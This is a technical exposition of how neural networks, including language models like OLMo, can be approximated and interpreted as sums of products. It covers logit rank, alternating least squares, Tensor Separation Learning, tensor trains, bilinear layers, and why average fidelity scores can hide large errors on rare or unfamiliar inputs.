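For OLMo-7b, the singular values fall roughly as 1/k^0.536, where k is the position in the list. Golowich and colleagues leave out the largest singular value when they fit this exponent. Summing the squares of the fitted values shows how much of the remaining mean square the next few terms would hold in a table with 10,000 rows. The last column uses 0.374, the exponent the team fitted to OLMo-1b before any training.

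| Terms after the first | OLMo-7b, trained | OLMo-1b, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 10% |
| 100 | 62% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 52% |

In a table of independent random numbers with the same shape, 100 terms would account for just over 1 percent of the mean square, so the trained model's table is far from random. But it also needs far more terms than "low-rank" usually suggests. Reaching 90 percent of its mean square takes about 2,600 terms, whereas one product accounted for 98.6 percent of the mean square of min(x, y).

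Golowich and colleagues study how the number of terms needed changes as the table grows. If the singular values fall faster than 1/k^0.5, the sum of their squares stays bounded, and the number of terms needed for a given relative error does not depend on the table's size. If they fall more slowly, the number of terms has to grow in proportion to the table once the required error is small enough. Tables with as few as a sixteenth of the entries gave nearly the same rate of decay, so Golowich and colleagues expect that rate to hold for the table of all plausible texts as well.

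A fixed number of terms can still be very large. At a rate of 0.536, the root mean squared error shrinks as 1/R^0.036 in a very large table, so halving it takes about 230 million times as many terms. The fitted rate also tends to drop slightly as the table grows, and a drop of 0.04 would put it below 0.5 and reverse the conclusion.

The approximation does better when measured by KL divergence, which suits language models. Golowich and colleagues convert the approximate scores into probabilities and compute their average KL divergence from the model's own probabilities, using the 50 chosen tokens per future and ranks from 5 to 500. The divergence is zero only for a perfect match. It falls roughly as a power of the rank, and the curves for larger and smaller tables nearly coincide. The divergence can be small even when the squared error is not, because adding the same amount to all the scores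 doesn't change the probabilities, and errors in the scores of very unlikely tokens hardly matter.

In their follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) sampled 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures from OLMo2-1b's own output and measured the average absolute error in the scores. The error fell as about 1/R^0.1, where R is the number of terms, so going from 5 terms to 500 reduces it by only 37 percent.

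Whatever structure there is comes from training. For the untrained model, the rate of decay is below 0.5, and the divergence doesn't follow a consistent power law as the table grows. The divergence from a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in OLMo-1b's training, then rose slowly towards its final value. The researchers don't know why, but the model may first learn broad patterns that a few terms can capture and later add finer distinctions that need more.

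All these measurements come from one team, and the largest model had 7 billion weights. No independent replications seem to have appeared as of October 2026. A rate so close to 0.5 needs checking on larger tables and larger models.

### Relations between prompts

If a table is close to low-rank, many of its rows are close to weighted sums of other rows. These relations could be accidents of the sample, so Golowich and colleagues tested whether they still hold for different futures. They shuffled all the tokens among the futures, which made the futures nonsense, and recomputed the best low-rank approximation. Its combinations of histories overlapped heavily with the original ones, far more than chance would explain. Different trained models also shared many of the same combinations, while the untrained model shared few with any of them.

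In another test, the team wrote a new prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for 40,000 other prompts, using 10,000 futures to find the weights. They then generated 15 tokens one at a time, applying the same weights to the other prompts' scores at every step. The resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than those from an earlier training checkpoint, or from the same model with only the last five tokens as context. Weights computed from the next token alone worked well for the first generated token but much worse after that. Even with shuffled prompts and futures, the full method beat these alternatives, though by a smaller margin.

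The relations therefore also hold for futures that weren't used to find them. However, the weighted sums could use all 40,000 prompts, so their success doesn't show that a few hundred terms would work as well.

### An equivalent network with linear updates

A model whose table has rank exactly d is equivalent to a much simpler network, the input-switched affine network, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017 as a language model meant to be easy to interpret. It keeps a list of d numbers and has one matrix for each token in the vocabulary. After each token, it multiplies the list by that token's matrix, and another matrix turns the result into scores for the next token.

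Golowich and colleagues let the matrices vary with position in the text. They prove that such a network with d running numbers can reproduce a language model exactly if and only if the model's table has rank at most d for every split of the text into history and future.

With d running numbers, every score is a sum of d products, because the history determines the running numbers, and the future and the candidate token determine what multiplies them. For the converse, choose d histories whose rows can be combined to give all the other rows, and let the running numbers be the weights that give the current history's row. Adding a token z to the history selects the columns whose futures begin with z. The same weights still hold for those columns, so a matrix can convert the weights into weights for the next set of d histories.

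This is the tensor train from the previous section, with the tokens as its inputs. But a low logit rank doesn't make a model easy to learn. A model of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, where a token usually gives the parity of certain earlier bits but is sometimes wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can learn this from examples alone.

The December 2025 paper avoids this problem by letting the learner request the model's scores after any text it chooses. Golowich and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can then construct a close copy of any model whose table is close enough to low-rank. The copy is close in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of texts.

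The theorem requires the average error of the best d-term approximation to be at most 1/d^C for some large constant C. The paper measured an error of about 1/d^0.1 and acknowledges the gap, so the theorem doesn't yet cover the models it measured. It also tests a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. With 4,000 terms, the copy wrote mostly grammatical sentences such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

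### Reading hundreds of terms

A sum with 500 terms is much smaller than a table with 5 billion entries, but it's still far more than the seven or so things people can handle at once. Each factor is a function of a whole text, so nobody can plot it as a curve. Because there are only two groups, the terms aren't unique, so no single term has a meaning of its own.

The equivalent network may be easier to analyse mathematically, because every update is linear, but it isn't a shorter description of the model. With 500 running numbers and 100,000 tokens, its matrices contain 25 billion numbers, more than three times as many as OLMo-7b has weights, even if the matrices are the same at every position.

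A single relation between two texts is easier to understand than the whole sum. For each of ten histories, Golowich and colleagues list the history with the most similar row. A passage about an airstrip in Nigeria is understandably paired with one about a Canadian military base that became a municipal airport. But a passage about removing price controls on airlines is paired with one about an organization's close ties to Green parties, and it isn't obvious what the two have in common.

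## Computing the terms from a trained network

An analyst can get a short sum of products for any network by running the network on chosen inputs and fitting the sum to its outputs. For layers of a special kind, the analyst can also calculate the terms directly from the weights.

### Fitting one input's curves at a time

Alternating least squares is the standard way to fit a sum of R products. The analyst supplies the queried points, the network's outputs at those points, R, and the kind of curve allowed (for example, a polynomial, or a separate height for each value of an input). The method returns R curves for each input.

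Finding all the curves at once is difficult because the unknowns multiply each other. If we fix the curves for all inputs but one, the sum is linear in that input's curves, and ordinary least squares finds the best ones. We do this for each input in turn and repeat the cycle until the error stops falling.

Suppose three inputs x, y and z can each be low or high, and the network outputs 2 when all three are high and 1 otherwise. We can fit a single product a(x)·b(y)·c(z) by first setting b and c to 1 everywhere. The best value of a(x) is then the mean of the four outputs at that x, which is 1 when x is low and 1.25 when x is high. The squared errors add up to 0.75.

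Now hold a and c fixed and update b. Where y is low, all four outputs are 1, and the product gives b times 1, 1, 1.25 and 1.25. Where y is high, one of the outputs is 2. Least squares divides the sum of each output times its multiplier by the sum of the squared multipliers:

b(low) = (1 + 1 + 1.25 + 1.25) / (1 + 1 + 1.25² + 1.25²) = 4.5/5.125 = 0.878

b(high) = (1 + 1 + 1.25 + 2·1.25) / 5.125 = 5.75/5.125 = 1.122

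This reduces the total squared error to 0.598, and updating c in the same way reduces it to 0.408. Further rounds approach 0.398, the lowest total any single product can reach. With R products, each value of an input has R unknown heights, so the update solves R linear equations instead of one.

With n queried points, R products and m coefficients per curve, updating one input takes roughly n(Rm)² operations. For the loan data, which has 22 inputs, a full round with 10,000 queries, five products and ten coefficients per curve takes about half a billion operations, or roughly a second on a laptop. But the method may need many rounds, and the analyst has to try different settings. Liu and Hiabu, who used alternating least squares as a baseline, report that the slowest tuning trial took about 100 hours.

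The error never rises from one update to the next, but it can stop falling before it reaches its minimum. For example, a network might output 2 when all three inputs are low, 1 when all are high and 0 otherwise. The best single product reproduces the 2 and leaves a squared error of 1. If b and c both start at 0.1 for low and 1 for high, then, apart from a common scale, updating a gives heights of 2·0.1·0.1 = 0.02 for low and 1 for high. Updating b then gives 0.004 and 1. The low heights keep shrinking, so the method converges to a product that reproduces only the 1 and leaves a squared error of 4.

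With only two inputs, the fit would have escaped from the same start. The low height of a would become 2·0.1 = 0.2, then that of b would become 0.4, and the heights would keep growing until their product reproduced the 2. The third input creates the trap by multiplying in another small number. The usual remedy is to start from several random sets of curves and keep the best result. Liu and Hiabu's baseline tries up to five. The baseline also penalizes large coefficients, which helps against the diverging terms that appear when no best fit exists.

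### Adding one product at a time

Greedy fitting fits one product to the network's outputs, subtracts it, fits another product to the remainder, and repeats until the error is small enough, so the analyst doesn't have to choose R in advance. With two groups of inputs, this gives exactly the terms of the singular value decomposition, so it is as accurate as fitting all R products together.

With three inputs, a greedy step can make the problem harder. The network that outputs 2 when all three inputs are high and 1 otherwise is a sum of two products, namely the constant 1 and a product that equals 1 when all inputs are high and 0 elsewhere. But the best single product is neither of these. Each of its curves is 1.325 times as high at the high value as at the low one. After subtracting it, what is left depends on how many inputs are high:

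| Inputs that are high | Network | Best single product | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.288 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.943 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.250 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.655 | 0.345 |

The leftover table is a single product multiplied by an additive function, so, like x + y + z, it has rank 3 and no best two-term fit. The best possible first step therefore increased the number of products needed from two, for the original network, to three for the remainder.

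Refitting can repair some of this damage. The faster method keeps all the curves and recalculates only the coefficient in front of each product, which is a single linear problem. The more thorough method lets every curve change, using the greedy terms as a starting point for alternating least squares.

### Tensor Separation Learning

Liu and Hiabu's method, Tensor Separation Learning, fits products of positive curves greedily and refits their coefficients. Each stage adds one product and subtracts another. The curves are step functions, and they are constant at the start of a stage.

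The program then tests ways to split one step of one input's staircase in two. For each side of a split, it calculates the best multipliers for the positive and negative products' curves. This is a linear problem with two unknowns because the other curves are fixed. The program makes the split that reduces the error most and repeats the process up to 250 times. Limits on the multipliers keep every curve above zero.

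To reduce the effect of chance, the program builds 200 or 500 versions of each stage on random resamples of the data. Some versions reach similar predictions with quite different curves, so the program discards those that differ too much from a reference version and averages the curves of the rest. It then refits the coefficients of all the products so far and passes the remaining error to the next stage. Running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of stages, versions, splits, data points and inputs. One tuning trial on one of the larger data sets took about 30 hours.

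Liu and Hiabu also give a way to read a stage. For each input j, they write the positive product's curve as bj·exp(dj) and the negative product's curve as bj·exp(−dj). The whole stage is then

2 · b · sinh(d)

where b is the product of all the bj, d is the sum of all the dj, and the coefficients of the two products go into b and d as constants. Since sinh(d) has the same sign as d and rises with it, b sets the size of the stage's contribution and d sets its direction. An input whose dj is constant only scales the stage.

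This is a neat way to plot a stage, but one stage can mislead. For example, the partial dependence on x1 is flat in the masked function x1²·x2·(1 + x3). From the first stage of their fit, Liu and Hiabu concluded that x1 and x2 only scale the output, while x3 sets its sign, which flips at x3 = −1. This describes the stage correctly, but the function's sign also flips at x2 = 0, and about a quarter of the inputs have x2 above zero. A single stage can't show both flips because it has the sign of an additive function, which can't be positive exactly when x2 and 1 + x3 have the same sign. Showing both takes at least two stages, with at least three positive products between them. Alternating least squares, with curves that could change sign, fitted the same data almost perfectly with one product.

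Another example uses house prices in California. Multiplying a longitude curve that peaks at Los Angeles by a latitude curve that peaks at San Francisco Bay also produces a peak where that longitude and latitude cross, in the desert near the Nevada border. For one district there, the first stage predicts $298,745. A later stage subtracts $115,753, and the full model predicts $149,491, compared with a true figure of $141,500. A reader who looked only at the largest term would think the district was about twice as expensive as it is.

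### What the error bound covers

Liu and Hiabu prove a bound for an idealized version of their method, in which every greedy step finds the best possible positive product. If all d inputs lie between 0 and 1, and f is zero whenever any input is zero, then after r products

root mean squared error ≤ 2V/√r

where V is the average size of the mixed derivative ∂ᵈf/∂x1…∂xd over the box. The proof writes f as a weighted mixture of products of steps, each of which is 1 when every input exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. The mixed derivative gives the weights, so their sizes add up to V. A theorem published by Andrew Barron and colleagues in 2008 says that greedy fitting with refitted coefficients approximates any such mixture at this rate.

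The bound can be very loose. The function min(x, y) is a mixture of step products with total weight 1, so the same argument gives an error of at most 2/√r with r products. The bound guarantees an error of 0.049 only with about 1,700 products, but a single product of two sine curves achieves that error.

The number of inputs does not appear in the bound, but Liu and Hiabu point out that the condition on f becomes stricter as inputs are added, because the derivative involves every input at once. For the product of sin(2πxj) over d inputs, V is 4ᵈ. With ten inputs, the bound is about 2.1 million divided by √r, even though the function stays between −1 and 1.

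Many ordinary networks don't meet the condition. A single neuron can compute max(0, x + y + z − 2), which is zero whenever any input is zero. Its slope jumps at the crease where x + y + z = 2, so the second mixed derivative has an infinite spike there, and the third is even more singular. If we rounded the crease over a width w, V would be finite but would grow like 1/w as w shrank. The bound therefore gives little reason to expect a short sum for a network built from max(0, z), although a particular network may still have one.

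### Results on 27 data sets

Liu and Hiabu compared their method with other readable models on 27 regression data sets. Their method had the lowest error in this group on five data sets and was among the top three on 17. Alternating least squares had the lowest error on 13, the Explainable Boosting Machine on five, shallow boosted trees on three, and a variant of Liu and Hiabu's method with a single unconstrained product per stage on one.

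The table gives the root mean squared error on test data for six of the data sets. "Additive with pairs" is the Explainable Boosting Machine, and "ALS" is alternating least squares. The last column shows the best of three tree-based models whose size was not limited to keep them readable.

| Data set | Additive with pairs | ALS, up to 2 products | ALS, up to 10 products | Tensor Separation Learning, up to 10 stages | Best large tree model |
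|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 997 | 682 | 624 | 369 |
| Miami housing | 91,777 | 95,687 | 99,427 | 89,693 | 82,325 |
| California housing | 48,866 | 195,728 | 62,162 | 49,376 | 44,971 |
| Social mobility | 20.21 | 7.73 | 22.88 | 9.48 | 17.65 |
| Airfoil noise | 2.13 | 2.31 | 1.84 | 2.07 | 1.29 |
| Fish toxicity | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.970 | 1.114 | 0.980 |

Alternating least squares wins more often but sometimes fails badly. On California housing, the version with at most two products had four times the error of the additive model. On social mobility, raising the limit from two products to ten tripled the error, even though the larger model can represent anything the smaller one can. Tensor Separation Learning was steadier on these two data sets but came last of the five methods on fish toxicity. All the figures come from one training-test split per data set, so small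 differences may not mean much.

Models with similar errors can also produce different curves. On bicycle rentals, Tensor Separation Learning with two stages had an error of 55.19, and the additive model with pairs had 55.36. But the Tensor Separation Learning curve for non-working days still had small morning and late-afternoon peaks left over from the commuting pattern, and these were much flatter in the additive model's curve.

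These models learned from real outcomes, such as house prices, so the benchmark doesn't measure fidelity to any network. To make a surrogate, an analyst would replace the outcomes with a network's outputs. These targets would have no noise, and the analyst could generate as many as computing resources allowed, including for combinations of inputs that the data lack. But a faithful surrogate would also have to reproduce any wiggles and creases in the network's function, even those that aren't needed to predict house prices.

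### Building a tensor train from queries

A tensor train carries a few running numbers from one input to the next. In *Tensorization of Neural Networks for Improved Privacy and Interpretability*, Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025) build one by querying a network around a set of N sample points, which can come from its training data. The method needs no access to the weights.

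For each input in turn, the program takes the earlier inputs from one sample point and the later inputs from another, and tries every allowed value of the input in between. It runs the network on all these combinations. A singular value decomposition of the table of outputs shows how many running numbers are worth keeping at that point in the chain. After doing this for every input, the program solves a set of linear equations for the matrices that update the running numbers.

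Like Neuman's recipe for two groups, the approach relies on the fact that a few well-chosen rows and columns of a low-rank table determine the rest. With 100 sample points and 22 inputs that each take ten values, the program needs about two million queries, whereas the full table has 10²² entries. For continuous inputs, the program builds the curves from a small set of fixed functions.

The sample points limit what the result can represent. With N of them, the program can find at most N running numbers at any position in the chain, so 100 points can't reproduce the 1,024 that a poorly ordered matching function needs. The result also misses any part of the function that no query reaches. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues found that random points were good enough for regular functions, while training data worked better for classifiers, whose outputs are often flat except for narrow peaks. They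 call their choice of points heuristic and don't prove it is the best. Many queries also join half of one example to half of another, so even with realistic samples, much of the fit is to inputs that would never occur.

The team applied the method to image and speech classifiers. They report that, after further training, tensor trains reached accuracy comparable to that of networks that classify voices by gender. This is useful for replacing the network, but during the extra training the tensor train no longer has to match the network's outputs, so it becomes a worse guide to the original. To demonstrate interpretability, they used a quantum state that physicists already know to be a short tensor train. The method recovered the state exactly from a limited number of queries, which shows that it can find a simple structure when there is one.

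### Exact Shapley values for the surrogate

Once an analyst has a sum of products, Shapley values take much less computation. An input's Shapley value is an average over subsets of the other inputs, and 22 inputs have about four million subsets. But if the inputs are independent, a product's expected output when only some inputs are known is just the product of the known inputs' curve heights and the other curves' means.

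The weight of a subset in the Shapley value depends only on its size, so we need just one total for each size. For a single product, these totals are the coefficients of the powers of z in

(m1 + u1·z)(m2 + u2·z)…

where uj is the height of input j's curve at the point in question, mj is the curve's mean, and the input whose Shapley value we want is left out. Multiplying out 21 such brackets takes a few hundred steps. For a sum of products, we repeat this for each term and add the results. No sampling is involved, so the answer is exact.

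However, it is exact for the surrogate g, not for the network f. Shapley values add when functions add, so

Shapley value for f = Shapley value for g + Shapley value for f − g

and the calculation leaves out the last part. If the maximum error over every combination of input values is ε, the last part is at most 2ε, because it averages changes in the expected value of f − g, which always lies between −ε and ε. A high share of variance explained gives no such guarantee at an individual point.

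For min(x, y), the single sine product explains 95.7 percent of the variance. At (1, 1), the network's output is 2/3 above its average, and each input's Shapley value is half of that, or 0.333. The surrogate's exact Shapley value is 0.241, 28 percent too low. The error comes from the surrogate, so more precise arithmetic wouldn't help.

### Reading terms from the weights of a bilinear layer

All of these methods treat the network as a black box, but in a bilinear layer the weights give the terms directly. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, without applying a nonlinear function such as max(0, z). *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) uses this structure to analyse image classifiers and small language models.

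If neuron a multiplies the sums wa·x and va·x, its output contains every product xi·xj with the coefficient wai·vaj. These coefficients form a tensor with three indices, one for the neuron and two for the pair of inputs. To explain one output, such as the score for the digit 5, we add up the neurons' tables of coefficients, weighted by how much each neuron contributes to that score. This gives a square table Q, and the score is the sum of Qij·xi·xj over all pairs. Since xi·xj equals xj·xi, we can make Q symmetric by averaging Qij and Qji.

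A symmetric table has an eigendecomposition, which turns the score into

λ1·(e1·x)² + λ2·(e2·x)² + …

Each eigenvector e defines a new coordinate, e·x, and its eigenvalue λ determines how strongly the square of that coordinate raises or lowers the score. The score is therefore an additive function of the new coordinates. For a layer that computes xy, the eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, which gives the same difference of squares as the earlier change of coordinates.

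The formula is exact for every input when it includes all the eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues shorten it by keeping the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. This gives the closest low-rank matrix to Q, but not always the closest outputs, because a term contributes its eigenvalue times the square of its coordinate. A term with an eigenvalue of 1 and a coordinate that is usually about 1 contributes about 1, while a term with an eigenvalue of 0.1 and a coordinate of about 10 contributes about 10. Ranking by eigenvalue would drop the second term first.

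Even the exact formula describes only what the layer computes, not how the computation is split among its neurons. A layer can compute xy with one neuron that multiplies x and y, or with two neurons that square x + y and x − y, combined as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Both layers have the same eigenvectors.

### Few eigenvectors in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with a single bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits and clothing. That layer is the only nonlinear part of these networks, so the eigenvectors explain the scores completely. In a model with 512 eigenvectors per digit, only a small fraction had non-negligible eigenvalues, and keeping just a handful for each digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01 percent. However, accuracy is an insensitive measure, since the scores can change considerably before a different digit scores highest.

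The eigenvectors can be drawn as images. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Retraining the network from a different random start produced a similar top eigenvector, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 to the original, where 1 means the same direction.

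One of two tests that go beyond looking at pictures used a puzzle in which a network labels a digit "true" if it resembles a hidden target image or that image's negative. An earlier team had solved the puzzle for a conventional network using several methods and access to the data. In a bilinear version, one eigenvector computed from the weights alone stood out and matched the target. The formula squares the input's coordinate along this eigenvector, so the eigenvector also responds to the negative.

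In the other test, Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to design patterns that, when added to an image, would make the network misclassify the digit. These patterns reduced accuracy much more than shuffled versions did. In a network trained without added noise, the eigenvectors also put weight on pixels at the edge of the image that are almost always blank, and patterns confined to those pixels could cause misclassification. An explanation fitted only to typical images could easily have missed this weakness.

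The number of important eigenvectors depends on how the network was trained. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, reduces this number. The effect of adding noise to the images is less clear, because the paper's main text describes a lower rank but the measurements in its appendix show more important eigenvectors.

### A harder case in language models

A language model has no short list of outputs like the ten digits, so Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They compared each feature's activation with the prediction from the top eigenvectors, counting only the inputs where the feature was active. The three language models had between 33 and 335 million weights.

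The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two. A correlation of 0.75 means that the two eigenvectors explain about 56 percent of the variance, but only with the best rescaling. This is impressive for two terms, but it leaves much of the variance unexplained. The correlations were generally lower when the data included inputs where the feature was inactive.

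One feature, which the team says it cherry-picked, becomes active after words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest. A feature for negative words affects the terms for these two eigenvalues about equally, so its effects mostly cancel when it appears alone, but together with a negation it strongly activates the term with the positive eigenvalue. Even for this cherry-picked feature, the correlation with the top two terms was 0.66.

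The result also depends on the autoencoder. The team trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation using two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoders' error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language model stayed the same, so a low rank can reflect the chosen directions as much as the layer.

These terms explain only one layer of the computation from text to prediction. Each additional bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so two layers already involve products of four inputs. A transformer also has attention layers, which mix information between words. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the approach can work for large language models, but they tested it one layer at a time.

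Most existing networks aren't bilinear either. The team converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its layers during 400 million tokens of extra training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the conversion. That is a fairly small increase for a model that is easier to analyse, but the eigenvectors explain the converted model, and someone would still have to check whether the original works the same way.

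## Errors that an average score hides

Analysts usually judge a short sum, whichever method produced it, by an average score, such as variance explained, over inputs that resemble the training data. A sum can score very well on average and still be badly wrong about some inputs.

### One input in a million

Suppose a network's output has variance 1, and an explanation matches it exactly except on one input in a million, where the two differ by 10. The mean squared error is 10² × 0.000001 = 0.0001, so the explanation accounts for 99.99 percent of the variance. But the error on the rare input is ten times the output's standard deviation, and if the network scores ten million loan applications a year, the explanation will be that far off on about ten of them.

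A test on 10,000 random inputs would probably miss the problem. Its chance of including at least one of the rare inputs is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 percent. Even if the test did include one, the mean squared error would be 100/10,000 = 0.01, and the explanation would score 99 percent. The largest error in the test would be 10, so an analyst should report that figure as well. (The sum with the best average isn't always the one with the smallest maximum error, as min(x, y) showed.)

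The average limits how often large errors occur, but not how large they can be. If a share p of the inputs have errors of at least t, those inputs alone contribute at least p·t² to the mean squared error. With a mean squared error of 0.0001, at most one input in 10,000 can have an error of 1 or more, and at most one in a million can have an error of 10 or more. But an error of 1,000 on one input in ten billion, with no error on the others, gives the same score.

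### What clean tests can show

Suppose an analyst counts any gap between the explanation's output and the network's above a chosen tolerance as a failure, and n random test inputs produce no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, the analyst can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

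For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the failure rate in the example. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. Running a network that many times is often practical, and the analyst doesn't need to know the true outcomes, but finding three million realistic loan applications may be harder.

The test inputs also must not have been used to choose the surrogate. If the analyst picked it from N candidates because it passed these same tests, there were up to N chances for a bad one to pass by luck. The bound then rises to ln(N/0.05)/n, or about 17/n for a million candidates. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives a similar bound for decision trees fitted to another classifier's decisions, which grows with the logarithm of the number of possible trees. The paper separately defines fidelity on a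 set of examples, which an analyst can measure directly, and fidelity on a probability distribution, which is usually what the analyst wants to know.

All of these bounds assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If the rare inputs in the example became 10,000 times as common, they would make up 1 percent of all inputs, and the mean squared error would be 1. If the output's variance stayed at 1, the explanation would account for none of it. A lender could cause such a shift by entering a new market. Someone could also cause one deliberately by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the network's output, and then using the trigger as often as they liked.

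### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how fidelity changes when the inputs change. They first trained small transformers on a Dyck language, a set of strings of correctly matched brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open.

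After training on 200,000 strings, the models were perfect on new strings with familiar nesting patterns and nearly perfect on unfamiliar patterns. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, their accuracy was about 75 percent.

The models find the matching bracket with attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key). The score for a pair of positions is the inner product of the two lists, here a sum of 32 products. Friedman and colleagues shortened this sum by computing a singular value decomposition of the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and keeping only the leading directions. With four directions, each score is a sum of four products, and each product is a function of the text up to the current position times a function of the text up to an earlier one. This is a low-rank sum for two groups,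 applied to one step inside the network.

The model with four directions matched nearly 100 percent of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. It matched far fewer on unfamiliar patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. Even with eight directions, it failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Friedman and colleagues also sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with its cluster's average, which produced a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar patterns. Their analysis suggests that the simplified versions keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions needed for unfamiliar strings.

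Someone who studied these simplified models would have underestimated the original. Another simplification had the opposite effect. The original spreads its attention over several positions, and Friedman and colleagues forced all of it onto the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where it would have led someone to overestimate the original. This simplification doesn't use any data, so the choice of sample can't be the only cause of such gaps.

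The team then trained larger models, with four layers of four attention heads each, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. The drop was small for spaces and keywords and larger for closing brackets and repeated names. In the worst case, reducing one head from 64 directions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in the other languages. That head seems to help the model copy words from earlier in the function.

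Some changes of input caused no visible gap between the simplified and original models. They still agreed on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because code written by people gives other clues about which bracket comes next. They also agreed in one test that required using the verb "jump" in longer instructions, although the training data contained "jump" only as an isolated word. All the models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time.

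These experiments simplified a step inside a network and left the rest in place. A global explanation replaces the whole input-output function, so the percentages don't apply to it. A surrogate fitted to outputs has an advantage because fitting directly minimizes the output error. A singular value decomposition of keys and queries instead minimizes the error in the keys and queries, so it can discard a direction that the rest of the network depends on.

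A surrogate is fitted to a sample of inputs, which does not show how the network behaves elsewhere. For example, x + y − 1 equals xy at three corners of the square where x and y range from −1 to 1, but is off by 4 at the fourth. Surrogates that multiply many curves together are especially risky outside the sample because the curves' errors also multiply. If each of ten curves is 20 percent too high, their product is more than six times the correct value.

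### Small variance, large effect

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a possible reason why the leading directions leave out something the network needs. They trained a network with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to produce two outputs. The easy output copied a single input, and the harder one was the parity of four different inputs. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy output accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network got the easy output right every time, but its parity output, which needed at least four directions, was no better than chance.

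Variance is a poor guide to importance here because the next layer can rescale its inputs. Suppose a hidden layer contains the numbers 10a and 0.1b, where a and b are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Then a accounts for 99.99 percent of the variance. But the next layer can multiply the second number by 100, which gives b as much influence on the output as a. Deleting the second number then removes b from the output, even though it removes only 0.01 percent of the hidden layer's variance.

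The imbalance also depended on training order and on how often a feature appeared. Training the network on parity first narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and features present in 10 percent of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. However, in one type of image network, an object's shape took up more variance than its colour, even though colour was easier to learn, and some combinations of training settings slightly favoured the harder feature.

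Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this bias could explain the results on brackets, if unfamiliar strings depend on harder features that account for little variance, but they didn't test this on the bracket models. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, 2025), uses homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how far a system's internal patterns can differ from what it computes. This technique performs calculations on encrypted data, so the stored numbers look meaningless even though the calculation is orderly.

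A surrogate fitted to outputs has a similar weakness when one output combines large and small effects. Suppose a model scores applicants by f = 10a + b, where a is +1 or −1 and b is the parity of four other inputs, also coded as +1 or −1. The best additive explanation is 10a, which accounts for 100/101, or about 99 percent, of the variance. Any difference in score between two applicants with the same a comes from the other four inputs, but a reader of this explanation would conclude that those inputs have no effect.

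### Networks that agree only on familiar inputs

Networks can also look the same on familiar inputs but follow different rules on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested. A network could therefore succeed by either counting brackets or checking the nesting, and all 270 were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar data.

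Li and colleagues then tested strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Some networks accepted these strings, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected them because the brackets were incorrectly nested. A small third group classified strings by the first symbol alone, although this rule would have failed on many of the training strings. The researchers suspect that these networks learned the first-symbol rule early in training and later suppressed it only on familiar data.

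A surrogate that matched one of these networks on familiar strings would match all the others almost as well, so a fidelity score from those strings could not show which rule a particular network would follow on the new strings.

The networks' internals were more informative. Networks whose attention on familiar strings tracked the positions where a closing bracket came too early usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But when Li and colleagues disabled the attention heads responsible, they found that some had worked against the nesting rule. The effects that disabling a head had on familiar strings were also only weakly correlated with the effects on new ones. So an experiment on a network's internals can also give results that don't hold for other inputs.

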